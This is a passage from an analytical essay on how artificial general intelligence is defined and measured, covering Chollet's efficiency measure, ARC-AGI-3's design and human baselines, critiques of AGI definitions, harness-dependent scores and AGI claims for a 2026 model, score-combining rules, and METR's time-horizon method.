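and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. The value is how much the tester cares about the task, and the skill is the level the system has to reach. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, not counting anything it has already absorbed. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in practice.

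Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.3. The task then contributes 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2 to the first system's score and 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1 to the second's. A third system that already contained the whole solution would get nothing, however well it performed, because the task's generalisation difficulty for that system would be zero.

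Chollet measures all these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. It implies that the tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, that practice must be limited, and that the test's designers must list the knowledge they assume. Chollet wanted to assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth. It includes a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry, and the understanding that objects persist and don't pass through each other and that some things act with goals. It excludes language and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

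One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as sprawling as intelligence reduces to the efficient acquisition of skills, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. Legg and Hutter had explicitly left the efficient use of computing power out of their definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because it had a smaller brain. This is a weaker objection to Chollet's definition than it seems, because the formula above counts information rather than brain size or computing power. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data.

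Someone who took twenty years to become an excellent surgeon is a harder case for Chollet's measure. That person gets little credit for their skill under the measure, even though the skill is almost all a patient would care about.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet turned the idea into a test called ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now believes that developers of leading models have trained them, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which would give them the unlimited practice that ARC was meant to rule out. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

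*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The Foundation doesn't explain the rules or the goal, and it tells AI models only that they are playing a game and should try to win. The player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

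The designers had to make the games unfamiliar but still solvable. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This test is a rough practical use of the complexity theory in Chollet's definition. They aimed to reject levels that random button-pressing would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some luck on the opening level.

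Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Official scores exclude systems with software written specially for the test, because the Foundation wants to measure how a system copes with problems that its developers didn't prepare it for. Keeping games private makes results harder for outsiders to check. *Schema* (2026), for example, reports results only for the 25 public games, because the private ones are not available for general academic use. The Foundation says that public-game scores are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI.

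To set the human baseline, the Foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score on the level is

(baseline actions ÷ the system's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because a player might get through the early ones by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

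The number of actions a system takes is a simple substitute for experience in Chollet's formula. Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works. The count doesn't include reasoning between actions, however long or expensive, so the Foundation reports the cost of a run separately.

The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people completed each game it kept. For many games, six or more did, but the typical participant may not have solved most of the games. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so a score of 100% means matching the people who succeeded, which is harder than matching an average member of the public.

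The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning unfamiliar games quickly is some evidence of this ability, but the games leave out most of what people learn, including languages, trades and how to get on with colleagues. Chollet wrote in 2019 that designers of an intelligence test should establish statistically whether success on it predicts success in the real world. For ARC, the Foundation mainly argues that progress on earlier versions coincided with AI becoming useful for programming. That is encouraging, but scores on many other benchmarks rose over the same period.

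### Can any definition settle the matter?

Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, and Chollet had to choose a range of tasks and how much weight to give each. Several critics argue that every definition of AGI depends on choices like these, and that better evidence about machines won't show which choices are right.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, such as democracy or art. Competent people never stop disagreeing about such concepts, because applying the word is partly a value judgement. Two people may know the same facts about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a real democracy.

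The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a system generally intelligent is partly to judge which abilities matter.
2. People with different values and interests judge this differently.
3. Evidence about what a system can do does not settle which abilities matter.
4. So more evidence about capabilities will not, by itself, end the dispute about AGI.

Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and the argument depends only on the four steps above. One of the conditions is that the rival parties recognise a shared example of the concept, and it is unclear whether they do. Chollet takes human beings as the example, while Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that made no reference to humans.

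Aguilera Briones uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficient learning did not. The result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other people might get somewhat different results. But the definitions measure such different things that some disagreement between them seems unavoidable.

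I find the third step convincing as applied to yes-or-no verdicts, but it doesn't show that the word is useless. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares pursuing AGI to driving towards the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago can pick a direction without choosing between Oakland and San Jose, and can tell after a day whether the car is closer. The choice starts to matter near the end of the trip. Similarly, people could agree that a new model is closer to AGI than an old one while disagreeing about whether either is AGI.

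Another reply is that people often adopt a convention without agreeing on the essence of the thing. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, though nobody believes that people mature overnight. Chollet similarly offers a definition because it is useful, and denies that it is the "one true" one. Aguilera Briones largely accepts the point, and recommends the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one built for a purpose. A definition of AGI can still move share prices and trigger regulation, so a company that writes the definition may profit from what counts as AGI. This is a good reason to have someone independent set and revise the convention rather than do without one.

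In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a more mathematical objection. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed how to combine their abilities into one standard. "Able to solve any problem" also fails as a definition, because some problems are provably unsolvable by any computer. Majumdar concludes that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use.

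This seems right about verdicts, as machines A and B above illustrate. But systems can sometimes be compared without a full specification. If a new system does at least as well as an old one on every task and better on some, its average score will never be lower, whatever weights a tester chooses. The weights matter only when each system is better at something. This makes Irving's reply more exact and shows its limit. If one model is better at mathematics and another at remembering last week's conversation, people may disagree about which is further along.

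The reply that people can agree on a convention works here too. Speed is also undefined without a reference point, but police can issue speeding tickets because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Burnell and colleagues' human baseline would similarly set one of the missing quantities, though testers would still have to agree on the tasks and their weights.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If testers score each task from 0 to 1 and move 2% of the weight from some tasks to others, the average can change by at most 0.02, so only a system near the threshold would get a different verdict. If they alter every task slightly, for example by rewording every question, a brittle system's score could collapse. Testers can check for this brittleness, which would be worth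 knowing about.

Another result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. But testers only need good evidence about the particular system they are testing, and they can get that without a procedure that works for every system.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to replace the term "artificial general intelligence". They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers now play far better. They conclude that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they treat those abilities as general when they aren't. Definitions that cover every computable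 task fail because no system with finite resources could do well at all of them.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't make the word "general" inconsistent, because the word can mean broad rather than unlimited, as it does in "general hospital". Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The objection to Legg and Hutter is also weaker than it looks. Their formula gives a score rather than a pass mark and puts most of the weight on simple environments, so a system can score well without being good at everything.

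Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument about what researchers should aim for. With limited computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually beat one that spreads its effort over many, and some of the most valuable tasks may be ones that people can't do. Irving's reply doesn't answer this, because Goldfeder and colleagues think the field has the wrong goal. Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in human abilities. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

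Speed of adaptation is easier to test than an endless list of skills, as ARC-AGI-3 illustrates. But a tester must still decide which tasks are important, which humans the system has to outperform and how quickly it has to learn. Two people could watch the same system learn the same tasks and disagree about whether it qualifies, because one thinks caring for a frail parent is important and the other counts only work that can be done at a computer.

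## Why the same system can pass one AGI test and fail another

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Testers have to decide these themselves, and if they want a single verdict, they also have to decide how to combine scores on different tasks. Each of these decisions can change whether the same system passes.

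GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar video games, depending on the harness. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, declined to call Astra AGI.

### The comparison group

"Human level" has meant something different in each version of the ARC tests. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the original version's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved each one that the designers kept. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes the panel's combined results.

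A panel can do much better than its members. Suppose ten people try every puzzle and each solves a random 40% of them. The chance that at least two people solve a given puzzle is

1 − 0.6^10 − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9 ≈ 0.95.

If the designers drop the 5% of puzzles that fewer than two people solved, they can truthfully report that humans can solve all the rest, even though the average person solves only about 42% of them.

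The real figures for ARC-AGI-3 are very similar. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) uses ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the scale ARC Prize applies to AI systems. Unfinished games explain part of the shortfall, and the scoring rule explains some of the rest. A player who takes twice the baseline number of actions on a level gets 25% for it, while a player who takes half the baseline number gets 115%, the maximum allowed under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The two scores average only 70%, because doubling the number of actions lowers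 a score more than halving it raises one.

momom2, a forum commenter, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" games and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published its rules and enough data for others to recalculate the human scores. But the commenter is right that 100% is not what a typical person would score.

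Astra's 62.7% falls well short of the official human baseline but is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The comparison with OpenAI's estimate is rough because Astra played private games and the estimate is for public ones, and ARC Prize expects somewhat higher scores on the private games it uses for leading models. Still, someone could reasonably describe Astra's result as either below or above human level.

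ARC-AGI-2 has the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize lists the average human score as 60%, though it isn't clear for which puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September 2026, which is above that average but below the panel's score.

Readers can easily miss such differences when results appear side by side. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual tasks, compares models with a human reference on several benchmarks. The reference comes from first-time players among the general public for ARC-AGI-3, from people recruited online for a second set of games, and from 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree for a set of visual puzzles.

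The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 can depend on a handful of people, because it counts only players who completed the level. If only two people complete the last level of a game, the slower one sets the baseline. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but that median also covers only people who completed the level. Astra's lead would be larger if the comparison included everyone who tried. However, ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline, and Astra may not have beaten that player on as many levels.

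### The rule for combining scores

Suppose testers agree on the comparison group and score a system from 0 to 100 in each of ten domains. To get one number, they need a rule for how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The generalised mean covers a whole family of such rules:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores in n domains, and p is a number the tester chooses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average (arithmetic mean). As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. Lowering p gives the weakest domains more influence, until only the lowest score counts.

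One system scores 57 in all ten domains, and another scores 95 in six domains and 0 in four.

| Rule | Ten domains at 57 | Six at 95, four at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57 | 57 |
| p = 0.5 | 57 | 34 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 57 | 0 |
| Lowest score (p → −∞) | 57 | 0 |

A tester who uses the arithmetic mean would conclude that the systems are equally close to AGI, while one who uses the geometric mean would conclude that the uneven system has made no progress. The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. A system that scored 50 in every domain would rank below the uneven system on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean.

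In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argued that the arithmetic mean makes uneven systems look more capable than they are. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning, so a high score elsewhere doesn't cancel out the weakness. Fourati re-scored Hendrycks and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with every value of p from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 fell from 58% (a point higher than the total given earlier) to 24%. The new measure puts both models much further from AGI but shows faster relative progress, because GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's instead of about twice.

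The exact figures depend on how the method treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16% because the method replaces any zero with one millionth to stop the formula from breaking down. With the domain scores given earlier, expressed as fractions of 1, replacing zero with one millionth gives about 15%, and replacing it with one thousandth gives about 31%. No memory test could distinguish a millionth of full ability from a thousandth. The overall score of 24% averages results like these, so it is also less precise than it looks.

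Fourati also compared the new scores with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's new score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the new scores, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities, and another benchmark could have matched the higher figure.

The stricter rules are useful for identifying which improvements would matter most. Fourati simulated a model with GPT-5's profile, except that its score for storing memories was 30 instead of 0. This change would raise the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, but it would raise the geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

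But scoring rules can be too strict. Helen Keller, who earned a degree and wrote a dozen books, could neither see nor hear, so she would have scored zero in two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and zero overall on the geometric mean. Long-term memory seems more essential to general intelligence than hearing does, but a formula that applies the same p to every domain can't reflect that difference.

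The rule for combining the ten scores matters when someone sets a pass mark below 100% or says a system is "halfway to AGI". It doesn't affect Hendrycks and colleagues' yes-or-no verdict, because they require 100%, and every version of the mean reaches 100% only if all ten scores do.

Averages can also hide changes between one model and the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The scores are nearly the same, but the models performed differently on specific tasks. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Astra invented far fewer facts and did better on long office tasks, but it got worse at other things, including a set of tasks weighted by economic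 value.

### The conditions of the test

An AI system may have to take many actions to finish a game in ARC-AGI-3, and the harness determines what information the system keeps from one action to the next. OpenAI investigated this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to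 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

These settings affected which company appeared to be ahead. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model a record score of 30.2%, almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's official result. OpenAI's 38.3% would have put it back in front, but unlike Anthropic's score, it was for the public games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that someone built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every developer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. An entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* illustrates why he ruled out the first kind. In April 2026, a harness into which its builders had put as much of their own intelligence as possible scored 95.3% on the public games. Leading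 models had scored below 1% on the test when it came out, according to The Decoder, so most of that 95.3% presumably reflects the builders' understanding of the games.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it write notes to itself. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

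| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
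| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with reasoning off than it did at maximum effort without the adapter, and the run cost slightly less. In the standard harness, it scored twice as high with reasoning off as with reasoning on low, possibly because a model with reasoning off has to do its working in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. The gap could also be partly chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For the same reason, the differences of a point or two between the adapter scores probably mean little.

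In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The two figures people quoted most, 96% of levels and a score of 99.9%, therefore come from different runs.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra's notes contained rules for each game in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves.

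### Which score belongs to Astra?

Some people regard 62.7% as the real result. The standard harness is the same for every model, so it's the better basis for comparing them. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A person who knew they would forget their reasoning after every move could write themselves better notes, and deciding what to write down is part of intelligence. Outsiders can also read a model's notes, while ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

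TNW argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system rather than to the model OpenAI sells. It also notes that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

Others consider 99.9% the better measure. People don't forget their plans after every key press, so in this respect the adapter comes closer to ARC Prize's policy of giving humans and AI systems the same procedure as far as possible. It uses ordinary features that any developer can turn on, and OpenAI states that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The adapter also contains no information about the games, so whatever Astra learned about them came from playing.

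The last point seems decisive if the question is whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because a harness that only preserves a model's own thoughts can't supply an ability the model lacks. The standard harness instead measures how well a model copes when most of its memory depends on notes. That is the better measure for someone choosing a model for work in which it will lose its reasoning between steps.

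The distinction is less clear for a more elaborate harness. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so the results might count as evidence of what it can do on its own, even though they should not be used to compare it with the people in the study.

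A score also leaves out cost. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run would have cost about $171 a game if it had covered all 110 private games, but it covered only some of them, so the actual cost per game was higher. Astra can therefore use actions more efficiently than people and still cost much more per game.

By November 2026, newer models from three companies had come close to Astra's higher score or passed it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says scores come from either the standard harness or the Provider Adapter, but *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness. It lists Astra at 99.95%, which matches the adapter run, so the other three scores probably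 come from adapters too. If so, the test can no longer separate the best models when they use adapters, though it may still separate them on the standard harness.

In the same list, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, although both tests come from one organisation. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles present all the information at once, while ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to find things out by acting, and DeepSeek's model was apparently good only at the first kind of task.

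### The claims of September 2026

At Astra's launch, Brockman told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but that readers could decide for themselves. TNW (2026) points out that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. Three days later, Huang replied to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang wrote that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. But Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, when Astra's results can't have been his reason.

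ARC Prize called Astra's performance a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill people can learn, but its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize had earlier cited the gap between people and AI on these games as evidence that AGI did not exist. That is consistent with not accepting a pass as proof of AGI. If an AGI must be able to learn anything people can, a system that fails to learn games people can learn is not an AGI, but one that passes still has to be tested on every other skill. In Turing's game, by contrast, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure.

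The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also found Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust its ability to build models of unfamiliar worlds would be, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. It noted that Marcus had helped to develop one definition of AGI but now relied on ten tasks from a bet, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence.

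The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. It therefore compared what was known about Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. The table below applies the same approach to the families of definitions discussed so far.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
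|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a person in conversation | AGI Society cites results only for earlier GPT models | Untested |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but no ranking against skilled adults across most tasks | Not shown |
| Equal to an educated adult in every cognitive domain | Strong results in mathematics and reasoning, but no comparison with adults domain by domain | Not shown |
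| Better than people at most paid work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, but no comparison with workers across the economy | Not shown |
| Earns high rewards across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score, and the formula has no pass mark | None possible |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 62.7% without it, but little evidence about other skills | Passed one test with the adapter |

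"Not shown" doesn't mean that Astra would fail. Its score of 41.4% on AutomationBench was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, and without a human baseline nobody can tell whether an experienced office worker would do better. The evidence does rule out some arguments for AGI. Anyone who thinks Astra qualifies because it is the most capable model overall has to explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, at 65.7.

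AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the solution, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone judging OpenAI's technology as a whole could count both models' work, but a claim about Astra can include only the work of making the solution checkable by computer.

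### What a checkable claim would specify

A claim that a system is AGI is checkable if another group could run the same test and discover that the claim is false. The cases above suggest what the claimant would have to publish:

- the system, including the version of the model, its reasoning effort, its harness and any tools;
- the definition, the tasks that represent it, and how testers chose them;
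- the comparison group, how many of its members failed, and whether the standard is a typical member, the best member or the whole panel;
- the scoring rule, the rule for combining scores, and the pass mark;
- the instructions, the time and money allowed, the number of runs, and how much the results varied;
- whether the developers could have seen the tasks, and who ran the test.

The claimant should also settle these points before seeing the results. Someone who chooses afterwards among three comparison groups, three combining rules and two harnesses has 18 possible tests, and can claim success if the system passes any one of them.

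ARC Prize's main result comes close to this standard. Astra, at high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% in one run on private games. The scoring scale is based on the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed each level. Anyone with access to the model and the games could repeat the test, but the claim is only about learning video games.

Brockman could have made a similar claim about AGI using OpenAI's own definition. For example, he could have said that Astra, working without guidance, produced work that clients preferred to the median worker's in blind comparisons, across occupations that together account for more than half of all wages. Many people would deny that this amounts to AGI, but they could at least check whether the claim was true.

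## Testing systems that exceed their testers

A blind comparison of this kind works only while clients can tell good work from better work. If a system outdoes the people testing it, the tasks may all be too easy, the testers may be unable to tell whether its answers are right, and it may score low because they failed to bring out an ability it has. These problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Writing harder tasks, for example, doesn't help testers who can't mark the answers to existing ones.

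### When the scale runs out

Some recent tests, including FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, already leave little room for higher scores, while others, such as AutomationBench, still leave plenty. A near-perfect score shows that a system can do the tasks in the test, but not how much harder the tasks could get before the system started to fail.

Saturation can also hide large differences in reliability. A system that scores 99.5% makes a sixth as many mistakes as one that scores 97%, which matters to anyone who relies on it thousands of times a day. But testers need a perfect score on about 300 tasks to be reasonably confident that a system's failure rate is below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). When failure rates are this low, a few errors in the answer key can matter as much as the system's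 own errors.

Human baselines also stop measuring progress once a system beats everyone in the comparison group, because its rank can't rise any further. *Levels of AGI* puts a system slightly better than every human at the same level as one that is vastly better. One way round this is to compare systems with each other, as people do with chess programs, which overtook the best human players long ago. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, wherever the two are on the scale. Such a scale has no upper limit, but it shows only which program is stronger. It also depends on rules for deciding who won, and most work has no such rules.

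METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the system takes, which is usually several times shorter. METR pays professionals, mostly software engineers and other technical specialists, to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A simplified version of the curve is

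chance of success = h ÷ (h + t),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the system's horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. (METR also estimates how steeply the curve falls, which this version fixes.)

Suppose a test's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and it has five of them.

| System's true horizon | Chance of doing a 16-hour task | Expected successes out of five |
|---|---|---|
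| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 |
| 48 hours | 75% | 3.75 |
| 144 hours | 90% | 4.5 |
| 432 hours | 96% | 4.8 |

Tripling a system's time horizon from 16 to 48 hours adds more than one expected success, but tripling it from 144 to 432 hours adds only about a third of one, too little to distinguish from luck. METR can't put an upper limit on a system's ability without tasks that the system fails.

In early 2026, METR began to run short of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had just expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted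 in the newsletter Understanding AI, stressed how noisy the estimate was. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the top of the scale, results also depend more on the testers' own choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Changing the tasks had larger effects. When METR moved to the expanded test, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimate of how long horizons have taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

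A noisy measurement can still be informative. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but concluded within two months that the forecast was much too conservative.

METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks extend the scale, but they take more and more skilled work to time. If a task takes an expert a month, or about 160 hours, ten attempts take 1,600 hours, and METR gets a time only from the people who succeed. For a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, there is no human time to measure.

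### When nobody can grade the answer

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm by hand that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, and for very large numbers the difference is enormous. On tasks like this, testers can grade a system far more able than they are.

Machine-checked proofs let a tester verify results in much of mathematics without understanding the proofs. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. If a mistake in a definition leaves no object that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the theorem is trivially true and the program will accept a proof of it.

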